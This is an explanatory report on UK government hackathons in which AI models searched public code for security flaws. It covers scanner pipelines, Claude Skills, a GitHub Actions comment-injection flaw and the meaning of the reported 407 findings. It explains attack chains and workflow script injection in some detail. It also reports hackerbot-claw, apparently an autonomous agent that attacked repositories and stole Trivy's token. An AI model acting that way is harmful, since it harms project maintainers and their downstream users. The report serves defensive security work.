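- Trivy finds an old version of the component that resizes anglers' photographs. A specially made picture can cause this version to run an attacker's commands.
- Hadolint finds that the photograph program runs with an administrator's powers.

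An attacker could upload a doctored photograph and run commands on the site's server. With the administrator's powers, they could install any tools they needed, then use the password from inside the network to read every home address in the database. A programmer who received the three results separately might have ranked the password as the least urgent.

Looking for such combinations by hand is slow. Forty findings make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, and almost none of them help an attacker. A model can quickly rule out most combinations and focus on those where one weakness gives an attacker something that another requires. The team gave each chain its own sub-agent, a separate agent with a narrower task. GC3 did not say why, but the usual reason is that each sub-agent can focus on the files relevant to its chain, and several can work at once.

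The last stage was triage, in which the model checked whether the findings were viable. Triage matters more for chains than for single findings because a chain fails if any of its steps fails. A step can depend, for example, on a page that the department has since removed. If each step has an 80% chance of working, a three-step attack has about a 51% chance of working and a five-step attack about 33%.

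Models can build long attack chains that work. In AISI's exercise, a model found a five-step attack that the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. But AISI's agents were working inside a running copy of its platform, where they could try each step and see what happened. The hackathon teams were only reading code, so they had to show by reasoning that each step would work.

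Starting with scanners also has a disadvantage, because a model given a ranked list of leads may spend most of its effort on them and neglect code that the scanners passed over. The discovery stage reduced this risk by having the model read the source as well as the list, but GC3 did not report how many findings came from outside the scanners' leads. That number would help other organisations judge whether the model had found new flaws or had mainly explained those that free tools had already flagged.

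### What conventional scanners miss

GC3 claimed that the models found things that scanners could not. It wrote that they could follow a flaw from one service into another, "which traditional scanners can't do", and could relate business logic to the technical workings of the code. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* makes the weaker claim that conventional scanners "often struggle" to detect such attack paths.

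Some conventional scanners can follow data a long way through a program. The free version of Semgrep mostly examines one file at a time, but the paid version can follow data from one file to another. Following data between services is much harder, because the services may be in different repositories and programming languages, connected only by a web address in a configuration file. A specialist can write rules for a particular connection, but somebody has to know about it first.

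Suppose the licence site sends each new angler's name to a separate service that prints letters. The site's programmers accept any characters in a name because they assume the printing service will remove anything dangerous. The printing service's programmers assume the site has already done so. An attacker registers under a name that contains a command, and the printing service runs it. Neither repository has an obvious fault by itself, but a model that reads both can detect that each team was relying on the other.

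Business logic means the rules that a program is supposed to carry out, such as who qualifies for a discount. Mistakes in it are hard to catch with fixed patterns because the code may look ordinary. For example, an angler might buy a licence, download it and ask for a refund. The refund code correctly returns the money, and the licence code correctly checks that the angler once paid. But nothing cancels the licence after the refund, so anyone can get a valid licence for free. The code contains no dangerous command for Semgrep to match, and a reader can only spot the mistake by understanding that a refund should cancel the licence.

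A language model can infer what the programmers intended from the comments, page text and documentation in the repository, and from what its training data covered about how refunds work. The inference may be wrong. For example, the department might let anglers keep the licence after a refund as a goodwill gesture, which would make the finding a false positive. Only the people who run the service can confirm whether it does.

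GC3 gave no figures for flaws of either type. Finding the one flaw it described in detail, in a GitHub Actions workflow, required following an outsider's text through several steps of an automated process, but GC3 did not say that the flaw crossed from one service to another. The teams were also limited in what they could trace, because an agent can follow a connection only if it has the code at both ends, and the first pilot covered only public repositories. The team with the six-stage pipeline ran it on each repository in turn, which could have made connections between services harder to see unless the agents could also open other repositories.

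### Five Claude Skills

Another department wrote five Claude Skills. A Skill is a folder of instructions that Claude can use for a particular kind of task, without any change to the model itself. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. The main file is ordinary text, and the folder can also hold reference documents and small programs for the model to run. Claude normally starts with only the name and a short description of each Skill, and opens the full instructions when a task needs them.

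According to GC3, each Skill covered a different domain, and together they condensed an audit of hundreds of services into a form that could be repeated. GC3 did not name the domains, which might have included logins, stored secrets and the handling of personal data. It also did not say whether the department carried out the audit before the hackathons or during them.

A Skill for access control might contain instructions like these, which are invented:

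- list every page that accepts an identifying number from the user
- for each page, find the code that compares the record's owner with the person who has logged in
- look for older routes to the same record that avoid this code
- report the file and line for each gap, with a severity from an agreed scale
- ignore the test folders, which contain made-up people

Staff might add the third instruction after finding the fault in the licence downloads. The agent would then look for old routes whenever anyone in the department ran the Skill on another service, such as a boat registration website or a campsite booking system, even if that service's programmers had never heard of the problem.

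Without such instructions, the results would depend heavily on who ran the search. One person might ask the model to "find security problems" while a colleague wrote two pages on what to look for. GC3 wrote that the Skills gave the department a "reusable, scoped, and consistent" approach for every repository and every operator. "Scoped" means that each search had limits, so an agent with the access control Skill had no reason to check the spelling of error messages.

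A large department with 300 services and five Skills would have to run 1,500 separate checks. Security specialists could hardly write new instructions for each one, especially since the government is short of them. With Skills, a specialist can write the instructions once and less experienced colleagues can run them, although somebody still has to judge the results.

The method is less repeatable than a scanner, because the model can give different answers on different days even when the instructions stay the same. A department can reduce the variation by moving the mechanical parts, such as listing all the pages, into a small program inside the Skill. It also has to maintain the instructions. If the specialist left out old phone apps, every search in the department will miss them, and the uniform results may make people overconfident. Once somebody notices the omission, a single correction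 to the instructions fixes it for the whole department.

The three methods are easy to combine. A department could write a Skill for each stage of the pipeline, or write one that runs Gitleaks first. The teams may well have borrowed from one another in the weekly sessions. GC3 later judged that a well-designed structure of this kind mattered more than the choice of model.

### Which models the teams used

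GC3 did not name the models the teams used. It mentioned Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 only as background. Value The Markets' *Insights from the GC3 Hackathons* reports that the teams used advanced models "such as" these two. This may be true, or it could be a misreading of GC3's introduction.

The Skills are better evidence, at least for one department. They are Anthropic's format, and GC3 called them Claude Skills, so that department almost certainly used some version of Claude, though not necessarily Mythos. Few organisations had access to Mythos that spring, while anyone could pay to use Claude Opus 4.6. Some teams may have used Mythos with AISI's help, but GC3 did not say so.

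The teams probably used several models between them. GC3 wrote that the hackathons confirmed AISI's finding that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well. This would be hard to confirm with only one model. GC3 also promised "additional models" for the second pilot.

Infosecurity Magazine did not name the teams' models either, but it asked what a new American export ban would mean for the hackathons. The ban barred non-American users from using Mythos and Fable, both Anthropic models. It took effect late on Friday 12 June, the day GC3 published its results, so it could not have affected the first pilot.

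The government had more reason to worry about its public code if the teams used models that anyone could buy, because attackers could have run the same search. In that case, the departments were fortunate to find the problems first. Few attackers could have repeated the search that spring if the teams relied on Mythos.

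## The flaw in a GitHub Actions workflow

The one flaw that GC3 described in detail was in a repository that supported "a key government digital service". It let a stranger run commands on one of the repository's build machines by posting a comment. The flaw was in a GitHub Actions workflow, one of the small programs that teams use to automate chores such as testing and releasing software, and not in the service's own code. GC3 did not name the service, the department or the team that found the flaw.

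### How GitHub Actions works

GitHub is a website where programmers store repositories and work on them together. Only people with the owner's permission can change a repository, even a public one. An outsider can make a copy, called a fork, edit it and open a pull request, which is a request for the maintainers to merge the edits into the original. Each pull request has its own page, where anyone with a GitHub account can normally comment.

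Suppose an angler who knows some programming notices that the fishing licence website misspells "trout" and opens a pull request to correct it. The maintainers can use a workflow to test whether the change breaks the site. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists steps and the event that starts them, such as a new pull request, a comment or a time of day. When the event happens, a computer called a runner carries out the steps. GitHub supplies temporary runners that start clean for each job, though an organisation can use its own machines instead.

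Some steps need a password, such as when a workflow logs in to the department's cloud account to release a new version of the licence site. The department stores these passwords and keys on GitHub as "secrets", which workflows can use. Each run also gets a GitHub token, a temporary key to the repository. Depending on its permissions, the token may let the workflow post comments, merge pull requests or change the code.

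Testing a stranger's pull request means running their code, and they may even have rewritten the workflow file, so GitHub restricts these runs. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the token can only read the repository, the run gets no other secrets, and a maintainer may have to approve it first. GitHub introduced the approval rule for first-time contributors in April 2021 to stop people from misusing the free computing time (GitHub, 2021), so the other two restrictions do more to protect the repository.

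### From a comment to a command

These restrictions don't cover ordinary comments. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists a comment on a pull request as a separate event from the pull request itself. When a comment starts a workflow, GitHub uses the version of the workflow file on the repository's main branch. Outsiders cannot edit that version, so GitHub gives the run access to secrets and doesn't ask for approval. This is safe as long as the workflow does nothing dangerous with the comment or with the outsider's code.

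Starting workflows this way is useful. For example, a maintainer can type a short command under a pull request and get a trial copy of the website with the proposed change. Some teams run much of their work through such commands, a practice known as IssueOps. The government's workflow may have done something similar, since GC3 mentioned deployment (installing software where people can use it).

The flaw had four parts. The licence site details below are invented, but the order follows GC3's account:

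1. An outsider posts a comment with a particular structure on an open pull request. On the licence site, the workflow might expect a request for a trial copy and a name for it, such as "trout-fix". The comment sets off a chain of workflows.
2. The approval rule does not apply. GitHub would have held a run started by an unknown contributor's pull request, but a comment started this one.
3. The workflow copies text from the comment into the deployment parameters, which are the settings for the installation. On the licence site, one of them would be the name of the trial copy.
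4. A later step, which GC3 called an "environment substitution step", inserts the settings where the workflow needs them. If the outsider has written a command in place of a name, the runner executes it.

GitHub's *Script injections* describes a common mistake in which a workflow contains a short script with a blank for the title of a pull request. GitHub pastes the title into the script before the runner reads it, so nothing separates the programmer's text from an outsider's. With the right punctuation, an outsider can make the title appear to end early, and the runner treats the rest as a command.

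Text can also pass safely through one step and become dangerous in the next. In *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, Lobacevski (2021) describes an add-on that copied GitHub comments into Jira, a program for tracking tasks. GitHub inserted the comment into a template, and the add-on then searched the result for its own kind of blank to fill. A commenter could run code on the runner by writing text that looked like one of these blanks. The government's flaw may have worked similarly, but GC3 did not publish the workflow.

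### What an intruder could have reached

An intruder could have run any command on the runner. If the runner was one of GitHub's temporary machines, GitHub would have deleted it soon afterwards, so the main danger was that the intruder could steal data from it. GC3 wrote that this could include the secrets available to the workflow and its GitHub token. GitHub masks secrets in a run's logs, but as Lobacevski pointed out, an intruder can disguise a secret before printing it or send it to another server.

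The GitHub token expires when the run ends. That leaves little time to use it, but Lobacevski showed that an attacker's server could receive a token and change the repository in a fraction of a second.

GC3 said an intruder's next steps might include manipulating pull requests, approving workflow runs, changing who counted as a trusted contributor and reaching further secrets. It did not explain how these steps were connected. The intruder could, for example, use the token to merge a trivial pull request of their own. GitHub may then stop treating them as a first-time contributor, so their later runs would no longer wait for approval. With enough permissions, they could also change other workflows to reach secrets that were unavailable to the first one.

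GC3 did not claim that an intruder could have altered the live service or read citizens' data. That would depend on which secrets the workflow held and whether a person had to approve each release. The flaw would be about as serious as one in the website itself if the workflow held a key to the live service, but much less serious if it held only a key to a test copy with invented names.

The department fixed the flaw. GC3 reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it or any of the other findings, but did not say how the departments had checked. An attacker's comment might still be visible under the pull request, though people can delete their own comments, and GitHub keeps workflow logs for only 90 days by default. GC3 called this workflow "legacy", so the flaw may have existed for much longer than the logs covered.

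The case also complicates FSFE's argument that attackers can still study a running service after its owner hides the code. Attackers could not have reached this workflow through the service's website, because they needed to be able to comment on a pull request. Making the repository private, as NHS England was doing with its own repositories, would have shut strangers out. The department could have had the same protection and kept the code public by working in a private repository and publishing a copy that did not accept pull requests or run workflows.

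### The standard defences

The underlying mistake was to let text from an untrusted person reach a privileged process that could execute it. The invented angler who registered under a name containing a command exploited the same mistake. GitHub's *Secure use reference* and its related guides recommend several defences:

- **Give the token few permissions.** GitHub advises letting it only read the repository's contents by default, and granting more to individual jobs that need it. An intruder could still run commands, but could not use the token to merge a pull request.
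- **Check who started the run.** A workflow can refuse commands from anyone outside the team.
- **Treat input as data.** The workflow can store the comment in a named variable that the script reads as it runs, instead of pasting the comment into the script. A command in the comment then stays a piece of text.
- **Separate untrusted work from privileged work.** One workflow can test a stranger's code without any secrets, and another can use the secrets without running that code. The privileged workflow still has to be careful with any files it receives from the first.
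- **Ask a person first.** A department can make a job wait for a reviewer's approval before it gets the most sensitive secrets.

Treating the comment as data would have removed the government's flaw only if every later step did the same, because a single unsafe substitution can reintroduce it. Checking who wrote the comment is easier to get right because the check is needed in only one place, but it does not help if an attacker has stolen a team member's account.

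GitHub tightened its rules during 2026, mostly for a different event, `pull_request_target`. A stranger's pull request can trigger workflows that start on this event, and those workflows have access to secrets. They are safe unless a programmer makes them fetch and run the stranger's code. On 18 June, six days after GC3 published its results, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard tool for fetching code that blocks such fetches in the most common cases. GitHub also planned to block the event by default in many public repositories from 2 December.

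Neither change would have protected against the government's flaw. GitHub stated that the June change did not cover workflows started by comments. The dangerous text was also in the comment itself, so the workflow did not need to fetch any code. GitHub (2026) also released a preview of central rules on who may start workflows and which events may do so, which might have helped. A department could use them to bar outsiders from starting workflows in any of its repositories, including old, forgotten ones. But somebody has to turn the rules on, and they were still in preview in August, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

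### Attacks on other projects

Attackers were already exploiting weak workflows before the hackathon results came out. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public repositories, including projects belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. Its profile described it as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, gives two counts of the repositories where the account ran its own code, at least four and at least six. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection against such attacks, but the published logs of several runs support Sharma's report.

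In at least three of the attacks, the bot started the workflow by posting a comment. At least two of these workflows did not check who had commented. At Akri, an open-source project, the bot changed a script in its own pull request and then posted a comment that made the workflow run the script. At Microsoft it hid a command in a branch name, and at DataDog in file names. These attacks differed slightly from the government's case, where the comment both started the workflow and carried the command. DataDog added a check on the commenter within nine hours, reduced the token's permissions and moved untrusted text into variables.

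The worst damage was to Trivy, the free scanner that one of the hackathon teams used. The bot stole a powerful access token through a weak `pull_request_target` workflow in Trivy's repository. Nineteen minutes after the run began, it used the token to change the repository directly. The attacker later deleted years of releases.

Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, replaced its passwords and keys on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March attackers used the ones it missed to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected nearly all the version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy inside other people's workflows, so projects that used a familiar label received malware. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the add-on stole passwords and keys before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua Security treats the events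 of February and March as stages of one attack.

GC3 did not say when the hackathon team installed Trivy or which version it used. The malicious versions were available only for short periods in March, so a team that installed the scanner at another time would probably have got a clean copy. But the attack shows how far the damage from one weak workflow can spread, because an intruder who controls a popular tool can steal secrets from the projects that use it and then use those secrets to attack others. In November, *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reported that a program for stealing workflow secrets had run in more than 1,800 repositories. It had spread through stolen tokens, so even repositories with well-written workflows were at risk.

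### Could a scanner have found it?

GC3 presented the flaw as a notable result of the hackathons, but did not say which method found it or whether a conventional scanner had flagged any part of it. The description allows a rough judgement of what a scanner could have done:

| Part of the flaw | Could a fixed rule flag it? |
|---|---|
| A comment starts the workflow | Easily, but the rule would also flag many safe workflows |
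| The workflow does not check the commenter | Probably, if programmers write such checks in a standard way |
| Text from the comment enters the deployment parameters | Yes, with a scanner that follows data between steps |
| The substitution step executes the text | Only if the scanner's rules cover that kind of substitution |
| The token can change the repository | Partly, because some permissions are in GitHub's settings and not in the code |

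The middle of the chain is the hardest part for simple rules to detect. When Lobacevski wrote about the problem in 2021, GitHub's rule for finding outsiders' text in scripts was quite precise, but it could not follow data from one step to the next. GitHub has since added workflow checks to CodeQL, its code scanner, and recommends them. The four scanners that GC3 named included Semgrep but not CodeQL. One of Semgrep's published rules for workflows looks for `pull_request_target`, so it would not match a workflow that starts on a comment.

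A model can read the whole chain, including a substitution tool that nobody has written a rule for, and work out that skipping the approval rule matters because the run has access to secrets. The model probably helped most with these two tasks.

Still, finding such flaws does not require AI. In *The danger of comments in pull requests*, dlemstra, a programmer who works on the image software ImageMagick, describes searching other organisations' workflows, finding one that executed code based on comments, and reporting it to Microsoft. According to Boost Security's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026), a conventional scanner called poutine had identified Trivy's weak workflow months before the attack, but nobody had fixed it. Even hackerbot-claw, by its own description, worked from a list of 47 known patterns.

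The government's example is good evidence that AI can help find a serious flaw in old automation, but weak evidence that conventional tools would have missed it. The department could test this by running CodeQL and poutine on the workflow as it was before the repair. Outsiders cannot run this test because GC3 did not name the repository.

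## June 2026: what 407 findings and £13,000 measure

In its case study, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) reported 407 findings and a £13,000 cost for using the models, but it described only one finding in detail. News reports and social media posts soon repeated both numbers, sometimes giving them meanings that GC3 had not.

### What GC3 reported

GC3 wrote that the findings included critical weaknesses that exposed services to authentication bypass, data exposure and remote code execution. Authentication bypass lets an attacker get in without a valid login. Data exposure lets people see information they should not, as in the invented case of the fishing licence downloads. Remote code execution was the risk in the GitHub workflow.

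Departments already understood some of the findings and had "compensating controls" for them. For example, a department that knows the staff page of its licence site has a weak login might accept connections to that page only from its own offices. The other findings were new to the departments. Only these count towards GC3's stated goal of finding "previously unidentified vulnerabilities", and GC3 did not say how many there were.

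Departments repaired all the critical weaknesses, but GC3 mentioned patches for high-risk ones only where departments had "assessed [them] as exploitable". A high-risk flaw that a department thought nobody could exploit may therefore still be in the code, and GC3 did not mention repairs to medium- and low-risk ones. Leaving some flaws alone can be sensible when programmers are scarce, but 407 is the number of findings, not repairs.

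### How the numbers changed in the retelling

Value The Markets, an investment website, reported "407 security vulnerabilities", which implies that every finding was real. Backlist, a site where a language model ranks posts from one person's timeline on X, also called the findings vulnerabilities. The post it ranked second on 15 June, by someone called Sam, correctly mentioned 407 findings, but Backlist's headline above it was *A £13k frontier-AI scan of UK government repos found 407 vulnerabilities* (2026).

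Infosecurity Magazine, whose claim of hundreds of patches went beyond GC3's account, also called the new findings "zero days". A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people responsible for the software, who have therefore had no days to fix it. GC3's phrase "previously unknown" has a similar meaning, but security people mostly use "zero-day" for flaws in widely used products, such as a phone's operating system. Such a flaw endangers many more people than one in the fishing licence site, which mainly affects anglers.

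Officials later became less careful too. In October, when the total included the second pilot, the Cabinet Office wrote in the body of its press release that the pilots had helped to fix over a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities, but it left out the word "potential" in the summary at the top.

The figure of "407 vulnerabilities" may be nearly right if the teams counted after people had removed the false positives, but it could be far too high if they counted what the agents first reported. GC3 mentioned filtering out findings in which the agents had low confidence, so the figure is probably not the agents' raw output, but a person may not have confirmed all 407.

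Raw findings can greatly outnumber checked reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used AI to search six open-source projects, in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The AI produced thousands of raw findings, which the companies turned into 99 checked reports. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is about 20 raw findings for each report. Either total would be an honest answer to how much the AI found.

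### What counts as one finding

The total also depends on how findings were counted. If 20 of a department's websites use the same faulty component for resizing photographs, a team could record one finding for the fault or 20 for the places that need repair. An attack path that combines three weaknesses could count as one finding, three or four. GC3 did not publish its counting rule, and the nine organisations may each have had their own.

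Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, recorded 18,016 instances of vulnerabilities among its customers but only 886 distinct vulnerabilities, so each one appeared about 20 times on average (Saini, 2026). Saini, a researcher at the industry body OpenUK, cites these figures in *Security and Vendor response* and objects that security vendors' totals are largely self-reported and hard to compare. GC3's total has the same two problems, although GC3 was not selling anything.

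### What the £13,000 left out

The teams used £13,000 worth of tokens, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings. The average organisation had 45 findings and used £1,444 worth of tokens, or about £360 for each of four weekly sessions. Individual organisations may have differed widely from these averages, since one team worked for a department with hundreds of services and another may have come from a small agency.

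The £13,000 excludes staff time, so the full cost per finding was higher than £32, which would pay for only about half an hour of a security specialist's time at £500 a day. GC3 did not publish the size of the teams or the cost of their time, so all the figures below except the token bill are invented to show how the total might add up.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | GC3's figure | £13,000 |
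| Hackathon sessions | Nine teams of three people for four days, at £500 a day each | £54,000 |
| Checking | One hour for each of the 407 findings | about £27,000 |
| Repair | 100 repairs that take a day each | £50,000 |
| Total | | about £144,000 |

On these assumptions, the sessions cost about four times as much as the tokens, which are 9% of the total. The cost per finding rises from £32 for the tokens alone to about £350. The teams probably did some of the checking during the sessions, which would lower the total. But the table leaves out the specialists from AISI and the NCSC, GC3's own staff and any work the teams did between sessions.

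The cost per useful finding also depends on how many of the 407 were both real and new. If half were, the departments spent about £64 in tokens on each. If only a tenth were, they spent about £320 in tokens on each, or about £2,300 with the invented costs of the sessions and the checking. That could still be a good price for finding a serious flaw, but not for finding a web page that reveals a version number.

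### What GC3 did not publish

GC3 had good reason to keep the details of individual flaws secret, because some of them may still be in the code. Totals for nine unnamed organisations would have been much less useful to an attacker. These would have helped readers most:

- **The number of findings at each severity.** Seven critical flaws and 400 trivial ones add up to 407, and so do 200 critical flaws and 207 trivial ones.
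- **The share that were new.** If departments already knew about most of the flaws, the models mainly confirmed old lists.
- **The false-positive rate.** Another organisation needs this to work out how many people it must set aside for checking. A team that can check 50 findings a week will cope with 60 if 50 are real, but may drown in 1,000.
- **The number and size of the repositories.** Forty-five findings in one small program would be alarming, while the same number across a large department's code might be a good result.
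- **The time to repair.** A flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it, so a department that finds flaws in a day and repairs them in six months has gained little.
- **A comparison with scanners alone and with human reviewers alone.** Without it, nobody can say how many of the 407 findings departments owe to AI.

How much searching £13,000 buys also depends on the size of the code. Suppose a typical repository has 50,000 lines, or about half a million tokens, and the model costs £5 per million tokens. One reading costs £2.50. If the agents read everything 20 times between them, each repository costs £50, and £13,000 pays for 260 repositories. If they read it 60 times, the money covers only about 87. The 407 findings could have come from a fairly quick search of many repositories or a thorough search of fewer. Chapman reports 548 repositories across the two pilots, which is consistent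 with either.

Published figures often omit the time to repair. Saini points out that none of the companies now selling protection against AI-discovered flaws publishes the share of its findings that get fixed in the public version of the software. Chainguard came closest when it launched Athena, a scheme for sharing unpublished flaws, and reported more than 20,000 findings and over 2,000 patches, or roughly one patch for every ten findings. However, one patch can fix several flaws, and some findings may have been duplicates.

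The team that started with scanners could easily have made part of the missing comparison by counting the confirmed flaws that the scanners had not flagged. Comparing the AI with people would take more work. GC3 could give a few specialists ten of the repositories and the same four days, without AI, and see which flaws they found.

The human comparison matters because the hackathons both gave the teams new models and got staff from nine organisations to spend a day a week looking for flaws in their own code. Some of that code was old, and perhaps nobody had looked at it closely for years. A month of searching would probably have uncovered some serious flaws even with older tools.

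### "No evidence of exploitation"

GC3 said there was no evidence of exploitation. This is reassuring, but it is a weaker claim than saying nobody had exploited the flaws. How reassuring it is depends on how hard the departments looked and what traces an attacker would have left.

Some attacks leave very few traces. In the fishing licence case, an angler who downloads other people's licences sends the site the same kind of request as one who downloads their own. The log might show that one account asked for numbers 48213, 48214 and 48215 in a row, but this would help only if the department had kept the log and somebody looked for the pattern. Alarms are also unreliable. In AISI's exercise on its own research platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the AI agents' activity, although a more advanced one detected some of it.

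The quality of the search matters, but GC3's statement would be the same whether the checks were weak or strong. Suppose there was a 10% chance that somebody had exploited a certain flaw, and the department's checks would have revealed this 30% of the time. When the checks find nothing, the chance of past exploitation falls only to about 7%. If the checks would have revealed it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

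An attacker may also have known about a flaw for a long time. Research by the American institute RAND, cited in a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. The average may be different for government websites, because their programmers can unknowingly remove a flaw when they change the code. But most departments probably don't keep detailed logs for seven years, so they could have lost the evidence of an early attack long before the hackathons.

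None of this suggests that anyone exploited the flaws. Most software flaws probably go unused, and an attacker who had stolen a large amount of data might well have tried to sell it or demanded a ransom.

### Whether it was good value

The teams found critical flaws in code behind government services, and departments had fixed all of them by 12 June, at most a few months after the first session. That made the work worth doing whatever the false-positive rate, because a single flaw that lets strangers past a login can expose everyone who uses the service.

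Repeating the search should also be cheap, because the teams have already built their tools and would mainly need to pay for more tokens and spend time dealing with whatever they find. At £1,444 each, tokens for all of the roughly 465 public bodies that Knowlton-Hung counted would cost about £670,000, a small fraction of the Action Plan's £210 million. Finding the staff would be harder, since three people working for four days at each body comes to 5,580 working days, not including repairs.

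Sam's post called the hackathons "a truly unbelievable return on investment". The low cost makes this plausible, but the return also depends on how much harm the repairs prevented, which nobody has estimated. Suppose the whole exercise cost £144,000, as in the invented example, and a serious breach would cost the government £2 million. The hackathons would then have paid for themselves if they reduced the chance of one such breach by about seven percentage points. Repairing several critical flaws could easily do that, though it might not if the flaws were already behind a firewall.

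Most of the June coverage repeated GC3's account without testing it. The NCSC's comments were better informed, but it had helped to run the hackathons and so was not neutral. Paul Chichester warned, "We can't patch everything", ten days before GC3 published, in the same talk in which he praised the models' speed. According to Witts, he said that the way organisations design their systems would be an important part of the answer. In May the NCSC had also told organisations to consider the legal, security and staffing risks before using AI to search for flaws, according to Digital Watch. So the NCSC was enthusiastic about the method but did not treat a long list of findings as a success in itself.

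The price could be compared with that of a penetration test or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting real flaws. The Ministry of Defence's first bug bounty, in 2021, also lasted about a month. Help Net Security's *United Kingdom’s MoD announces the results of its bug bounty program* reports that 26 hackers took part and that one found a faulty login setting that would have let an intruder change permissions. But it gives neither the cost nor the number of flaws, so we can't calculate a price per flaw to compare with GC3's £32.

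The two prices would cover different things anyway. In a bug bounty, the organisation normally pays hackers only after it has accepted a report as real, so they go unpaid for fruitless searches. With an AI model, the department pays for every token, including those spent on false positives, and its staff then have to work out which findings are real. A fair comparison would set the reward for an accepted report, plus the cost of running the scheme, against the cost of tokens and staff time for each confirmed flaw.

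## The four official lessons and the evidence from other exercises

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) drew four lessons from the hackathons for other organisations that want to search their code with AI:

1. Architecture matters most, meaning how a team divides the work between models, tools and people.
2. The model matters less than how people use it.
3. Triage is essential.
4. Finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it.

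GC3 published no results for individual teams, so outsiders can't check the lessons against the hackathons. Other groups ran similar searches in 2026, and some measured what GC3 had only observed.

### How much structure helps

GC3 wrote that the strongest results came from using models as "tightly scoped components inside a structured pipeline", which let teams cover more code while limiting false positives. The chain of agents, the scanners and the Claude Skills all fit this description. But GC3 did not describe any team that simply told an agent to find flaws, so readers cannot compare these approaches with an unstructured search.

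*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports a more controlled test of the harness, the software and instructions that surround a model and direct its work. The test used about 150 files of a working open-source program. Nobody had published the program's flaws, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

A scanner picked out suspicious files, a model investigated them, and the same model then rechecked its own findings. The researchers varied what the model received for the investigation. Three of the versions were:

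- short instructions, which asked for security vulnerabilities and little else
- long instructions, which added a severity scale, a table of common kinds of flaw and advice on avoiding false positives
- the long instructions plus a map of the code, which listed the functions that call one another and the places where outsiders' input enters

The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

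| Model | Short instructions | Long instructions | Long instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

GLM-5.1, a mid-range model that anyone can download, found more than twice as many flaws with the long instructions as with the short ones. GPT-5.5 found only 8% more, which could be chance, because the researchers ran each version just twice and the totals varied between runs. The map helped only Gemma, the smallest model. The other three found fewer flaws with the map than with the long instructions alone, so extra structure can also make results worse.

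The long instructions reduced the share of false or unresolved reports for three of the models, including GPT-5.5, where it fell from 10% to 6.5%. For GLM-5.1, the share rose from 13% to 28%. Each GLM-5.1 run also cost about five times as much, so this model may have found more flaws partly because it did more work.

These results support writing down what a specialist would look for, as one department did in its Skills, especially if the team uses cheaper models. They give less support for using a long chain of agents that challenge one another, because every version in the experiment had the same single recheck.

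A team can also structure a search without fixing the order of the steps. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes IronCurtain, a prototype in which a central agent decides which specialised agent to run next. The central agent never reads the code and relies on a shared journal of the other agents' findings. This could suit a search where each discovery changes what is worth checking, although a fixed pipeline is easier to repeat across hundreds of repositories.

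Structure may matter more for attacking a running website. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports a test on five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities. General-purpose frontier models found 4–8% of them, or 10–19% with professional testing tools. Specialised agents that followed a penetration tester's method detected more than 50%, but the researchers calculated that figure separately for each type of vulnerability, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The researchers work for an AI company and were arguing for specialised models.

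### Whether the choice of model matters

GC3 wrote that many frontier and near-frontier models "perform comparably at scanning code" if the team designs the task well. It attributed this to research by AISI and said the hackathons supported it, but did not name a study. None of the posts that AISI had listed on its blog by 26 October appears to compare how well models scan code, so GC3 may have meant internal work.

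The closest published comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which came out in July, after the hackathon results. AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were suitable for someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest for a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

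GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. It was also cheaper than Opus 4.6, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 on the tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model, performed like Claude Opus 4.5 and cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 on the tasks that both always solved.

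This fits GC3's claim, but the tasks also covered skills such as breaking codes and exploiting flaws, so they are not a direct test of reading source code. The gap was wider on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step break-in. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

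Frontier models also differ on hard tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results for expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them. Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a little below the 73% AISI first reported for it. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%.

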